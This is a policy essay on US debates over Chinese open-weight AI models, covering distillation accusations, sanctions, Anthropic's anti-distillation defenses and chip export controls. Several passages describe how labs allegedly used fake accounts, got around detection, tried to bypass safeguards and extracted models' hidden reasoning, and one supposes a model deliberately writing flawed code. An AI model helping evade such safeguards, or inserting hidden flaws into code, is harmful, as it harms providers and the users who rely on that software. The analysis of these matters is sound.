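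The House committees worry about a different kind of dependence, in which a company could build its product on free Chinese models and later have to pay for the next version or spend months replacing them. They cite licenses that, like Kimi K3's, make large commercial users negotiate separate terms, and reports that Beijing has considered limiting foreign access to its best models. The company would still have the old weights, but they would fall behind newer models. This is a reason to avoid depending on any one supplier, American or Chinese. A ban would make that harder by leaving fewer suppliers to choose from.

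### Huang, Gurley and the charge of neo-mercantilism

Nvidia's Jensen Huang told Axios on July 21 that American companies should "absolutely" be allowed to use Chinese models. He expects free models to introduce more people to AI, and many of them to then pay for closed services that are more convenient, reliable and capable. He sees zero chance of China forcing American companies out of the market (Axios, *Nvidia's Jensen Huang defends Chinese AI amid Kimi panic*, 2026). He also disputes that a downloaded model gives Beijing a back door, because a company can modify the model and run it in a sandbox, an isolated environment that controls what it can reach.

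A sandbox can stop a model from sending data to China, but the model could still write code with deliberate flaws, which would matter once the company used that code outside the sandbox. Huang's general position is at least consistent, since he also opposes limits on powerful American models. He wanted Anthropic to sell Claude Mythos, its restricted cybersecurity model, to "everyone".

Bill Gurley, of the venture capital firm Benchmark, focused on the motives of Anthropic and OpenAI in a Washington Post essay that July. He wrote that both were preparing to sell shares at valuations near $1 trillion, that these valuations depended on extraordinary profit margins, and that free models were the fastest-growing threat to those margins. OODA Loop's *Open models for AI were inevitable* reproduces the essay's opening, in which he describes giving a model away as a business strategy with a thirty-year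 record. He calls treating ordinary competition as a security threat a "category error". But a product can be both competitive and dangerous, so we can't judge from the size of the margins whether the danger is real.

Gurley had made this argument before Kimi K3. In 2023, after OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, asked the Senate for AI regulation, Gurley said that incumbents were attacking open-source AI "precisely because they know it's their biggest threat", as Fortune (2023) reported. People in the labs' position were therefore warning about open models more than a year before R1, so Chinese competition cannot fully explain the warnings, which helps the labs' case a little.

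OpenAI's statements in July 2026 are hard to reconcile. One executive warned of a "dystopian hellscape" dominated by Chinese open-source technology, according to Semafor's *US tech firms debate curbs on Chinese AI* (2026). A spokesperson told Axios that Chinese progress was "not an argument against openness" but a reason for national rules that would let the government evaluate new models quickly. OpenAI then signed the letter, which it probably would not have done if it wanted only to shut out open models.

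The Internet Governance Project had gone further, calling OpenAI's March 2025 submission "neo-mercantilist". Mercantilists use trade policy to increase the power of the state. In the project's view, OpenAI wanted to become a national champion that the government would promote and protect. The submission promised people the freedom to benefit from AI but asked the government to keep some foreign AI away from them. The project also noted that OpenAI used the Chinese threat to argue against more than 780 state-level AI proposals.

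Its best point is that OpenAI mixed up DeepSeek's app with its downloadable model. But like the headlines, it exaggerated the ban that OpenAI had proposed. It also declared that DeepSeek "is not state-subsidized", with no more evidence than OpenAI had given for the opposite.

The project also predicted that treating one Chinese product as a security threat would lead to restrictions on many others, from home routers to cars. The House committees' report offers some support for this, citing Huawei's telecoms equipment and DJI's drones as precedents for acting on AI. The federal government also restricted new foreign-made drones in December 2025. The committees would presumably answer that each product carried its own risk.

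### Chinese official replies

When Kratsios accused Chinese firms of copying American models in April 2026, the Chinese government replied that it "firmly opposes this" and urged the United States to respect facts and stop suppressing Chinese technology, PBS reported. In July, Li Yang wrote in the state-run China Daily that Amodei was using national security to protect "a closed-source monopoly business model". He also accused Americans of a double standard for describing learning from Chinese models as "engineering" but learning from American ones as "theft". His examples were Thinking Machines, which had reportedly built on DeepSeek's architecture, and an Anthropic model that had reportedly identified itself in a test as Alibaba's.

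The first example is weak because DeepSeek published its architecture for others to use, whereas Anthropic's complaint is that Chinese labs got around its restrictions. The second would be a closer parallel if Anthropic had breached Alibaba's terms by training on its outputs, but a model getting its own name wrong is poor evidence of that, since chatbots' answers are all over the internet.

Li Yang also wrote that Washington had produced no public evidence that Chinese companies illegally extracted proprietary weights or data. The accusation concerns answers collected through false accounts, not weights. But he is right that the public case depends heavily on the accusers. Fedasiuk, who favors sanctions, concedes that the evidence identifying the culprits has so far come from the victim labs' investigations.

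### Punishing fraud without banning distillation

Fedasiuk, a fellow at the American Enterprise Institute who used to advise the State Department on China, agrees with Gurley that the government should not protect Anthropic and OpenAI from competition, but he wants it to protect them from theft. By February 2026, Anthropic had traced to Moonshot more than 3.4 million exchanges with its models, made through hundreds of fake accounts and a system built to avoid detection. Fedasiuk thinks Washington should punish a lab for that conduct but treat a lab that trains on the open internet, or on models whose owners allow distillation, as a fair competitor.

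Fedasiuk thinks nobody could enforce a general ban on distillation, because a provider cannot see whether a customer puts an answer into a product, deletes it or saves it as training data. A lab with no account could also collect answers that other people had posted online. To enforce the ban, the government would have to monitor what every customer does with ordinary text. Even if the government succeeded, Fedasiuk argues, the ban would "artificially protect two or three frontier labs" and harm all the other developers who use distillation.

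Other writers on AI policy make much the same distinction. Interconnects' *The distillation panic* supports stopping Chinese labs that hack or manipulate American services, but objects to the label "distillation attacks" because it will make people suspicious of a technique that universities and companies rely on. Sokhansanj's *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic* (2026) argues that policymakers should find out how much distillation contributes to the threat before restricting anything.

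Fedasiuk names several existing laws that the government could use:

| Legal tool | How it would work | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Computer Fraud and Abuse Act | Prosecutors charge those who gained access without authorization | The suspects are mostly in China |
| Wire fraud statutes | Prosecutors charge a scheme to obtain something of value by deception | The same |
| Trade secret law | The lab argues that its model's behavior, across millions of answers, is a secret | The lab sells those answers to the public |
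| Entity List | American suppliers need a license to sell controlled goods to the lab | It cannot recall published weights |
| International Emergency Economic Powers Act | The president blocks dealings with the lab | American customers could lose access too |

Copyright is missing because American law requires a human author, as Fedasiuk explains, so a model's answers alone do not qualify. He considers trade secret law a better fit, since customers must identify themselves, pay and accept limits on use. The theory is plausible but will be hard to apply to a company that sells answers to millions of people. The false accounts would probably matter here too, because American trade secret law lets a competitor reverse-engineer a product but not obtain secrets by misrepresentation.

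IAPS's *AI Distillation Attacks* suggests that the government consider sanctioning DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax under a 2022 law against trade-secret theft. In Just Security, Fedasiuk proposes escalating in phases. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal body, would first learn to verify accusations independently, because otherwise Washington would be punishing a foreign company on its competitor's word.

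A penalty for fraud could have much the same effect as a ban. Fedasiuk himself says that, depending on the tool, sanctions could cut Chinese labs off from American cloud services and Western business customers. A start-up that uses Kimi K3 through an American host would lose it in either case, even though it had defrauded nobody. The Entity List may be milder. Zhipu is already on it, and Hugging Face was still able to use Zhipu's model in July, although Axios' source thought that listing Chinese labs would effectively cut off American access. Sanctions that forbid Americans to deal with a lab would probably deter many more hosts and customers.

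A different objection, published in Lawfare, is that export controls and sanctions make Chinese labs more dependent on their government for resources and so more willing to serve its priorities. Fedasiuk does not expect sanctions to stop a determined lab, which can buy answers through middlemen in other countries, but he hopes they will make copying slower and more expensive.

He also thinks the labs should do more themselves. He calls their services "embarrassingly porous" and argues that a company that wants the government to treat its answers as strategic assets should guard them accordingly. Anthropic replies that it often cannot identify the accounts until they have extracted a great deal, PPC Land reports. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reports that in October 2026 Anthropic stopped users from editing earlier parts of a conversation, a way of extracting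 the model's reasoning. By then the government had not put any Chinese lab on the Entity List for distillation.

### The labs' own use of other people's work

In 2025 the Internet Governance Project quoted a reader who called it "particularly ironic" that OpenAI objected to distillation after arguing that it could not build its models without using other people's intellectual property. This has become critics' favorite charge of hypocrisy, since AI labs defend their own training on copyrighted works as fair use, the exception in American copyright law that allows some copying without permission.

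The usual reply is that the two cases differ in how the lab got its data. Anyone can read a public web page, whereas the Chinese labs allegedly gave false names, accepted terms they meant to break and built systems to avoid getting caught. Someone who thinks all training is fair use can consistently object to lying.

This reply works well against false accounts but covers little else. A customer who signs up honestly and then trains on the answers has broken a contract, which is normally a matter for a civil suit. Many websites also forbid automated copying in their terms of use, so a lab that ignored those terms is in little better position than that customer. If Moonshot collected Claude's answers from public websites, it did what American labs did to gather their own training data.

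The American labs didn't use only public text either. Anthropic trained on pirated books and paid $1.5 billion to settle the resulting lawsuit. If labs should be judged by how they obtained their data, Anthropic failed its own test. Fedasiuk answers that the authors could sue Anthropic in an American court and get paid, while no court will make Moonshot pay Anthropic anything. That is a good argument for finding some penalty that reaches Moonshot. But the settlement left Anthropic free to sell Claude, which suggests that a comparable penalty for Moonshot would be a large fine rather than exclusion from the American market.

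The labs could remove most of the inconsistency by treating honest training on lawfully obtained material as fair, whether the material came from a newspaper or from Claude, and asking the government to act only against deception. They would then have to rely on contracts to stop ordinary customers from distilling their models, and would have no claim against a lab that had only collected their answers from the web.

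### What the critics stand to gain

The critics have commercial interests too, and Huang is open about his. "Free AI should be great for chips," he told Axios, and *As Washington panics about Chinese AI* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) quotes him saying that more use of AI meant selling "a lot more NVIDIA computers". OpenAI and Anthropic are trying to depend less on Nvidia's chips, so companies that run open models could become Nvidia's main customers. Replit, which builds its coding product on other companies' models, would like them to be cheaper. Its president, Michele Catasta, said Chinese models could "apply some price pressure, which is something we would all welcome". Forlini, who interviewed some of the people involved for Fortune, wrote that she did not believe any side's talk of democracy and American leadership, and that everyone weighing in had a business reason to prevent a ban.

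Forlini inferred most of these motives from how the companies make money, not from internal documents, but the list of signatories fits her account. Nvidia, AMD and Intel sell chips. CoreWeave and Lambda rent them out, Together AI and Fireworks AI host open models, and Uber and DoorDash buy AI for their own operations. Gurley, who invests in start-ups, made the same point in a text message to Newcomer (2026): "Anyone not at the model layer wants this to happen." Artzi (2026) complains in *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions* that self-interest on all sides has kept the debate shallow.

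These interests weaken some claims more than others. Start-ups that say a ban would raise their costs are describing their own interest directly, and Lindy's bills are reasonable evidence for what they say. Competition policy also normally counts lower prices for buyers as a public benefit. Nvidia's claim that open models make everyone safer deserves more suspicion, because Nvidia would sell more chips whether or not the claim was true.

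The start-ups' savings also don't account for risks to other people. If a Chinese model put a hidden flaw into a start-up's software, the customers would suffer, and they may not know which model the start-up uses. Fedasiuk therefore wants the Federal Trade Commission to require AI services to disclose their base model and where they process data, like a nutrition label. Customers could then decide whether the lower price was worth the risk, though he expects price-sensitive start-ups would mostly still choose the cheapest model.

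## How much of the rivals' progress came from copied outputs

American officials who call Chinese models stolen are claiming that Chinese labs collected answers from American models and trained on them, that the labs broke a contract or a law by doing so, and that this is why Chinese models are nearly as good. There is strong evidence that the labs collected answers. Whether a lab broke a law depends on how it got them, and how much they helped is still mostly guesswork.

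### The accusations from February to September 2026

OpenAI and Microsoft began investigating DeepSeek shortly after R1's release. OpenAI suspected DeepSeek of tricking its models into revealing the reasoning that OpenAI hides from customers. On February 12, 2026, it took the complaint to the House committee on China. The Taipei Times reported that OpenAI relied on activity it had seen on its own platform. An internal review had linked some accounts to DeepSeek employees, who had allegedly disguised where their requests came from and written programs to collect the answers.

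The committee's chairman, John Moolenaar, responded that Chinese companies had "ripped off OpenAI to build DeepSeek". This goes beyond what OpenAI had observed, because a company's employees can collect answers from a rival's model without their own model depending on them. David Sacks had also said in 2025 that there was "substantial evidence" of distillation from OpenAI's models. His statement is useful because he later accused the closed labs of wanting the government to remove their competition.

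Eleven days after OpenAI's memo, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges (a prompt and its answer) with Claude. Anthropic said it had identified the labs with high confidence from internet addresses, data attached to the requests and, in some cases, reports from other companies that had seen the same users. It traced accounts to particular researchers at DeepSeek and matched others to the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. It caught MiniMax while the company was still training its model, and the timing matched MiniMax's published plans. When Anthropic released a new version of Claude, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

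Any customer might switch to a better model that quickly. Anthropic suspected distillation because hundreds of coordinated accounts sent tens of thousands of variations on the same narrow prompts. DeepSeek came first in the announcement even though it accounted for less than 1% of the exchanges. Nathan Lambert, a researcher who helps build the open Olmo models, suggests in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* that DeepSeek was listed first because Americans know its name best.

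Michael Kratsios made the distillation charge official in a White House memo on April 23. In June, Anthropic accused operators affiliated with Alibaba of what it called the largest known distillation campaign. The operators used more than 25,000 fraudulent accounts to hold 28.8 million exchanges between April 22 and June 5, according to Lawfare's *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem*. In September, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) extended the accusations to seven labs and gave much larger numbers.

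| Lab | Exchanges reported in February 2026 | Exchanges reported in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Over 12.1 million in 14 days of July |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Over 23 million from May to July |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | No count |
| Alibaba | Not accused | Over 151 million from May to July |
| Zhipu | Not accused | Over 3.4 million in 17 days of June and July |
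| Xiaomi | Not accused | Over 400,000 in 20 days of March and April |
| SenseTime | Not accused | No count |

The June and September figures for Alibaba overlap in time, so adding them would count some exchanges twice. The jump from 28.8 million to 151 million could mean that Alibaba sped up after June 5, or that Anthropic later traced more of the traffic to it. The campaign peaked at nearly 3 million exchanges a day.

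Not all of these exchanges were for training. Anthropic alleges that Moonshot secretly passed some customers' requests to Claude, almost 300,000 of them in one ten-day period, and presented the answers as Kimi's. Moonshot kept at least some of the answers for training. DeepSeek allegedly did the same with selected users of coding tools. Zhipu used most of its exchanges to clean up reasoning it had already collected. Alibaba also used Claude as an assistant in its own research, which broke Anthropic's ban on Chinese users but isn't distillation.

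If Moonshot was serving Claude's answers under Kimi's name, some of Kimi's reputation may be due to Claude. Open weights make this easy to check. A tester can run Kimi K3 on rented American chips, where no request goes to Anthropic, and compare the results with those from Moonshot's own service.

In July, Kratsios accused Moonshot of copying Claude Fable, Anthropic's best generally available model. The most detailed public account, which Anthropic published in September, does not support this official charge. Anthropic, which has the best view of the traffic, wrote that Fable had come up in only one distillation case, and the attempt it describes was by Zhipu. Zhipu's staff wanted Fable's cybersecurity skills, failed to get past its safeguards and turned to Claude Opus 4.6 and another American lab's model. The vast majority of the requests that Moonshot relayed went to Opus, a less capable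 model than Fable. Kratsios may have had other evidence, and Moonshot could have bought Fable's answers from a reseller without Anthropic noticing.

Most of this evidence comes from companies that want the government to act, but some comes from China. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents, and AsiaOne published the results in *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026). In an April 2025 paper, Alibaba researchers described using OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-4o to write training material for smaller Qwen models. Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University and the delivery company Meituan used GPT-4o to generate plans for coordinating AI agents, then trained a smaller model on those plans.

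These papers are strong evidence that Chinese developers train on American models' answers, though they don't confirm the numbers of exchanges or the use of false accounts. When US Commerce Department officials raised the matter in Chengdu in July, Chinese regulators defended distillation as a standard technique. They said they were open to acting against conduct that amounted to intellectual-property theft, but promised nothing specific.

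### Contract, theft and trade secrets

OpenAI restricts the use of its models' answers to develop competing models, with some exceptions, and Anthropic forbids it without permission. A Chinese lab that opens an Anthropic account under a false name and trains a rival model on the answers also breaks Anthropic's ban on Chinese customers.

Suing over the breach is difficult when the customer registered under a false name in another country. American companies have also enforced the rule unevenly. Lambert recalls that academics and open-model developers in the United States worried a great deal about the rule in 2022 and 2023. The providers took no action against the smaller developers, and the worry had faded by late 2024.

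A lab may also train on answers without having agreed to anyone's terms. Anthropic alleges that SenseTime bought conversations with Claude from data vendors that got them from services that sit between users and the model. SenseTime could argue that it never promised Anthropic anything about those conversations. That argument would not cover Anthropic's other allegation, that SenseTime used Claude itself to write its distillation software and run the training.

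Some of the alleged conduct would be criminal even if nobody had trained a model. Anthropic says Chinese labs get access through middlemen who open accounts with stolen payment cards and use login details stolen from real customers. But to charge a lab, a prosecutor would presumably have to show that it knew what its supplier was doing.

Trade secret law might apply more broadly, and Toner offered the Senate a narrower theory than Fedasiuk's. If distillation lets a lab recreate a competitor's training data, that could count as acquiring a trade secret by improper means. A model's private reasoning seems more likely to qualify as a trade secret than its answers, because the American labs try to hide it. Copyright gives the labs little protection, since a model's answers have no human author.

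Distillation itself was still legal in November 2026, according to AsiaOne. US officials seem to have been more careful in private than in public. In Chengdu they told the Chinese regulators that some of the collecting "could amount to" intellectual-property theft, according to people familiar with the talks. Toner advised Congress against measures aimed only at distillation. She thought they could do more harm than good if they limited how American companies sell their models or diverted investigators from more serious problems, such as Chinese use of AI in cyberattacks.

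### A worked example

The number of exchanges is a poor measure of their effect, as Anthropic's first figure for DeepSeek, 150,000 exchanges, shows. If each exchange contained 4,000 tokens, the total would be 600 million tokens. That is about 0.004% of the 14.8 trillion tokens DeepSeek used to train V3, the model underneath R1, according to its technical report.

The 14.8 trillion tokens were for pretraining, the first and largest stage, in which a model learns to predict the next token in a collection of text. Developers then fine-tune the model on a much smaller set of worked examples to teach it to answer questions the way they want. DeepSeek used about 800,000 examples at this stage for R1. If every exchange became one example, 150,000 exchanges would make up about 19% of a set that size.

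The 150,000 exchanges therefore look trivial next to one stage of training and substantial next to another. Both percentages compare only sizes and don't measure how much DeepSeek gained. DeepSeek reported that its own models had generated most of R1's examples, and Anthropic has not tied the exchanges to R1.

The share of tokens is an especially poor guide to how much a model gained from copied outputs, because tokens differ in what they teach. Most pretraining text is ordinary writing, and another billion tokens of it would hardly change the model. A few thousand well-chosen solutions can teach a model to check its work or recover from a failed step. In November 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University reported picking about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, having them translated and building 10,750 training examples for a large Qwen model. DeepSeek's R1 paper contains stronger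 evidence. Smaller models from Alibaba and Meta became much better at mathematics after DeepSeek fine-tuned them on its 800,000 examples, with no further training.

Some exchanges matter even though they contain little text worth copying. In reinforcement learning, a model tries a problem many times, each attempt is scored, and training makes high-scoring behavior more likely. DeepSeek had Claude grade answers against a list of criteria. A grade is only a few tokens long, but it can influence a whole training run. Lambert doubts that DeepSeek used Claude this way in a live run, because DeepSeek's access was spread over so many accounts, and thinks it was probably experimenting.

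Wildeford, in *China Is Reverse-Engineering America's Best AI Models*, compares a lab that copies a rival's outputs to a restaurant owner who orders a rival's famous dish hundreds of times to work out the recipe. Nobody could tell from the number of copied outputs how much the lab had learned, and some of what it learned might not suit its own model. Lambert writes that researchers have often seen a student model get worse after training on a teacher model's answers, for reasons that are hard to predict, so a lab has to do its own research to use them well.

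The estimate also depends on the assumption of 4,000 tokens per exchange. Lambert assumes 10,000 to 25,000, which is reasonable for coding agents that read long files. The table compares the largest campaigns with DeepSeek's training sets, using 4,000 tokens as the low figure and 25,000 as the high one.

| Campaign | Tokens | Share of 14.8 trillion pretraining tokens | Exchanges compared with 800,000 examples |
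|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, reported in February | 0.6–3.75 billion | 0.004–0.025% | 0.19 times |
| Moonshot, reported in February | 13.6–85 billion | 0.09–0.57% | 4 times |
| MiniMax, reported in February | 52–325 billion | 0.35–2.2% | 16 times |
| DeepSeek, 14 days of July | 48–303 billion | 0.33–2.0% | 15 times |
| Alibaba, May to July | 604–3,775 billion | 4.1–26% | 189 times |

These figures are upper limits, because the labs used many of the exchanges to serve customers, clean data or write software. Even so, DeepSeek collected about 80 times as much in two weeks in July as the February figures showed, so people can no longer defend the labs by arguing that it collected too little to matter.

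### How much the copying helped

Writing in Interconnects in February, Lambert estimated that the 150,000 exchanges would make a negligible difference to DeepSeek's next model. He guessed that a small team had collected them without most of the company knowing. He estimated that Moonshot and MiniMax had collected 150 to 400 billion tokens between them, which could meaningfully improve the later stages of training. For comparison, the fine-tuning set for Olmo 3 had 20 billion tokens, and he thought it would be reasonable to make it ten times larger.

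He still did not consider distillation a crucial factor in the Chinese labs' success. His main reason was that the best models now need a great deal of reinforcement learning, in which a model has to learn from its own attempts. Generating those attempts takes most of the computing power, and Claude's answers cannot replace them. The Chinese labs' published research has convinced him that they do reinforcement learning very well.

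Lambert's own work depends on training with other models' answers, so he has some interest in keeping the practice respectable. He also wrote before the September figures came out. His dismissal of DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges doesn't apply to 12.1 million, though his point about reinforcement learning holds at any scale.

In one respect, his account makes distillation look more important. A lab without enough chips can pay an American company to generate training data on American chips, and only for what it uses. He thinks this is far easier than smuggling tens of thousands of chips into China and setting them up. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters much the same thing. One expensive question to an American model gives a team an answer it can reuse many times. Distillation would then matter most to the labs that export controls hurt most. Anthropic drew this connection when it argued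 that copying undermines the controls.

Toner told the Senate in April that distillation was unlikely to be the only reason, or even the main one, that Chinese labs keep up. She thought several other factors were at least as important and described Chinese scientists as innovative. She also gave examples of other threats to American labs, including a 2023 break-in to OpenAI's internal messages and the theft of confidential Google files, many of them about the company's AI chips, by a former employee who was convicted in January 2026. She did not trace any Chinese model to either theft. Still, a small role for distillation would not by itself prove that Chinese labs had done the rest honestly.

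A US official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers disagreed, calling it one factor among others, such as engineering, algorithms, data and model design. All three spoke anonymously, and none gave Reuters a measurement that an outsider could check. Tarun Chhabra did estimate the size of the effect, saying that distillation had halved the American lead, but his estimate is still a guess.

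The Chinese documents Reuters reviewed do not settle the disagreement. They show that distillation is common in Chinese industry and that Beijing encourages it, mainly to make AI cheap enough for factories. They don't show the government telling companies to copy American models. Most of the projects Reuters describes trained small systems for particular jobs, often with teachers such as GPT-4o that were out of date by 2026. A model that manages a few coding agents is far less capable than Kimi K3. The Shanghai Jiao Tong researchers themselves warned that heavy reliance on distillation could stifle original work and leave developers waiting for others' breakthroughs.

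Anthropic says that in its own experiments, distillation brought significant gains in coding, data analysis, reasoning and tool use, with fewer exchanges than the Chinese labs had collected. This is direct evidence that exchanges on this scale can help. The experiments don't show how much the exchanges added for a lab that already had good data and its own reinforcement learning, which depends on what the lab would have done instead. Moonshot, for example, could have paid people to write examples or generated more with its own models, though either would have taken some time and money.

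Timing limits some of the claims too. Moonshot released K3 on July 16, so whatever it collected in the second half of July came too late for that model. Exchanges from May could have gone into the last stages of K3's training, but probably not into the earlier, expensive pretraining.

Distillation probably saved Chinese labs time and computing power, especially in coding and agent work, but they would probably have built good models without it. It may have saved them a few months or many. A distilled model also doesn't necessarily stay behind the model it learned from. Anthropic's mid-sized Sonnet was once ahead of the larger Opus, and Lambert believes this was partly because Anthropic had distilled it well from unreleased versions of Opus. He thinks it is unlikely, but not impossible, that a Chinese model will overtake the American model it was distilled from.

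### The defenses of October 2026

If copied answers were essential to Chinese progress, cutting off the supply should slow it. American labs have started trying this. By September, Claude was showing users a summary of its reasoning instead of the original, and Anthropic had made the reasoning harder to extract by other means. The company had also improved its software for detecting collection and begun to demand proof of identity from suspicious accounts. On October 12, Anthropic announced in *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) that early evidence suggested its new methods had cut the data distillers collect by around 90 to 99%.

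That figure covers only "reasoning tokens extracted by distillers", which Anthropic said had fallen 10- to 100-fold, according to Reuters' *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026). Anthropic can only count what it detects, so the count would fall whether a lab stopped distilling or found a method that escaped detection. Anthropic also still sells access to its models' final answers, which distillers can use for training. Hiding the reasoning probably protects a model's mathematical skills, where the steps matter most, better than its coding skills, because a student model can learn much of what it needs from the finished program.

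Signs of an effect appeared six weeks later. Zhipu, known abroad as Z.ai, missed its planned November release of GLM-5.5, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). A person familiar with the matter said better safeguards against distillation were part of the reason. A person familiar with Moonshot said the same safeguards had slowed that company too. Moonshot had begun distilling from Google's and Meta's models instead, according to Reuters reporting cited in Constantin's *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation* (2026).

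These reports deserve some weight. If the sources are close to the labs, they were admitting something the labs would rather hide. Moonshot would also have little reason to look for new teacher models if it had no use for them. The reports are the closest thing so far to evidence of what happens when copying becomes harder.

But the delay has other possible causes, and the person who mentioned the safeguards called them only part of the reason. GLM-5.5 has about 3 trillion parameters, four times as many as the model behind Zhipu's other recent releases, and a jump that large can easily go wrong. Zhipu has also been moving some of its work to a new data center with Chinese chips, and switching hardware mid-project can slow a lab for months.

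On November 19, a new US rule began requiring licenses to supply Chinese firms with large amounts of computing power from data centers abroad. GLM-5.5 had already fallen behind before the rule took effect, but the rule could push it into the first quarter of 2027 or later. Moonshot, which rents computing power abroad to train its models, expects the time between major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses that access entirely. That would put Kimi K4 at around the middle of 2027. If both models come out late, it will be hard to separate the rule's effect from that of Anthropic's defenses, and the Commerce Department and Anthropic could each claim credit.

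The two effects might still look different. A shortage of chips should slow all of a lab's work, including pretraining and serving customers. Losing Claude's reasoning should mostly hurt the skills the labs were copying, such as agentic coding and tool use. The rule should also hurt Moonshot more than Zhipu, which has some Chinese chips of its own, while better defenses at the American labs should hurt both. This comparison would be rough, since each lab can respond differently, but more informative than release dates alone.

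Some evidence from November suggests that the rivals' own engineering mattered too. On November 23, Zhipu released GLM-5.4, built on an existing model with 750 billion parameters, and said a new design made it as good as models three or four times larger. If that claim holds up, it is the kind of engineering that the two people who disputed Washington's view had in mind. In early December, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was only about three months behind the best closed models. It may have been trained on answers collected before the defenses improved, so the gap in 2027 will be a better test.

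The American labs did all of this without any new law, by changing their own products and closing accounts that broke their terms. If most of Anthropic's reported reduction is real, that weakens the argument that only sanctions can deal with distillation. The argument still has some force, because a lab that defends itself well may mostly shift the copying to its competitors. Zhipu moved from Fable to models it judged less well protected, and Moonshot moved from Claude and OpenAI's models to Google's and Meta's.

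Stronger defenses can also hurt honest customers. Toner warned that nearly anything a company does to stop distillation will sometimes catch legitimate work, and a developer who has to prove his identity or loses access to the model's full reasoning may switch to another provider. Lambert points out that a lab could end most copying by offering its best model only inside its own products, but he doesn't expect any leading lab to stop selling access to developers.

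Cooperation between labs would make it harder for copiers to move from one to the next. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic already share some information about distillation under a 2015 cybersecurity law. But according to Toner, their lawyers tell them to limit this sharing in case the government treats cooperation between competitors as a breach of antitrust law. She asked the Justice Department to clarify what they may share, which it could do by publishing guidance.

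## Lobbying over chip export controls and what the controls do

A Chinese lab that has collected millions of Claude's answers still needs chips to train a model on them. Chip controls can therefore hold a lab back even when nobody stops the copying. Anthropic has lobbied for tighter controls since R1, and Nvidia, which sells the chips, has lobbied against them. Washington has changed its policy several times over that period.

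### How a chip shortage slows an open-model lab

A lab needs computing power to run experiments, train models and serve users. DeepSeek reported that the final training run for its V3 model took 2.788 million chip-hours on 2,048 Nvidia H800 chips, or about 57 days. With half the chips, it would have taken about 114 days. DeepSeek could have kept to 57 days by training a smaller model or using less text, but the model would have been weaker.

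Experiments probably matter as much. Researchers test ideas on small models before the final run, and most of the ideas fail. A lab with fewer chips can test fewer ideas, so it has less evidence when it has to commit to its one large run. Reinforcement learning adds to the demand for chips.

Amodei estimates that the cost of reaching a given level of performance falls about fourfold a year, which gives a rough way to calculate how long a shortage of computing power delays a lab. A lab with a quarter of a leader's computing power would reach the leader's present level in about a year, and a lab with half would take about six months. This assumes that the lab gets the full benefit of new techniques and adds no chips. Adding chips would shorten the delay.

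A shortage of chips for serving users does less to keep an open-weight model off the market. Moonshot presumably lost some income when it stopped taking new subscribers in July 2026, but people could soon get K3 from other companies. Such a shortage may give Chinese labs a reason to publish their weights, since foreign hosts can then serve the users that the labs can't.

Chip controls cannot recall model weights that people have already downloaded. Amodei made this point about safety in Anthropic's July statement, but it applies equally to competition. A control starting in November 2026 does not affect K3's price and can only delay or weaken K3's successors. That would still help a leading firm a lot, because a free model loses much of its appeal once closed models are far ahead.

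### The H20 and H200 decisions

Nvidia designed the H20 for China after the United States tightened its export limits in October 2023. Members of Congress asked for the H20 to be restricted soon after R1 came out, and Anthropic asked for the same in March 2025, because the chip's fast memory made it good at generating text. In April the government told Nvidia it would need a license to sell the H20 to China, and Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge for chips and purchase commitments it could no longer use.

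Anthropic and Nvidia then argued in public. Anthropic wanted more money for enforcement and cited smugglers who had hidden chips in a fake pregnancy bump or packed them with live lobsters. Nvidia replied that American firms should innovate rather than "tell tall tales". In May, Jensen Huang called the export controls "a failure" that had helped Chinese chipmakers win Nvidia's customers.

Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang met President Trump in July 2025, and within days Nvidia announced that the government would license the H20 after all. In August, Nvidia and AMD agreed to pay the government 15% of their revenue from these chip sales to China. This deal makes the security case for the original restriction look weaker, because the payment doesn't make the chips any less useful to the Chinese army. Beijing then discouraged Chinese companies from buying the H20.

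The next dispute was over who could buy chips first. In October 2025 the Senate put the GAIN AI Act into its version of the annual defense bill. The act would have made chipmakers offer advanced chips to American customers before selling them to China. Nvidia opposed it. Microsoft supported it publicly, and Amazon reportedly did so in private. Both buy huge numbers of Nvidia's chips, so they would have benefited directly. Congressional negotiators dropped the measure that December.

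On December 8, 2025, Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to China. The chip has more than six times the H20's raw computing power. The Commerce Department's rule followed on January 15, 2026. Officials had previously presumed they would refuse a license for such a chip, but under the rule they judge each application separately, as Baker McKenzie explains in *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*. An exporter must show that American customers have enough supply and must have an independent American laboratory test the chips.

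ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau* lists further conditions. The total computing power of the exported chips may be no more than half that of the chips the exporter ships to American customers for use in the United States. The exporter must also describe how the buyer will keep military users from renting the chips remotely. The government collects its share through a 25% tariff when the chips enter the United States for testing, according to *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026).

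Nvidia was allowed to sell the chips to China, but the supply test and the 50% limit gave American buyers some of the priority they would have had under the GAIN AI Act. Anthropic got nothing it had asked for, and in January 2026 its CEO, Dario Amodei, compared such sales to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea.

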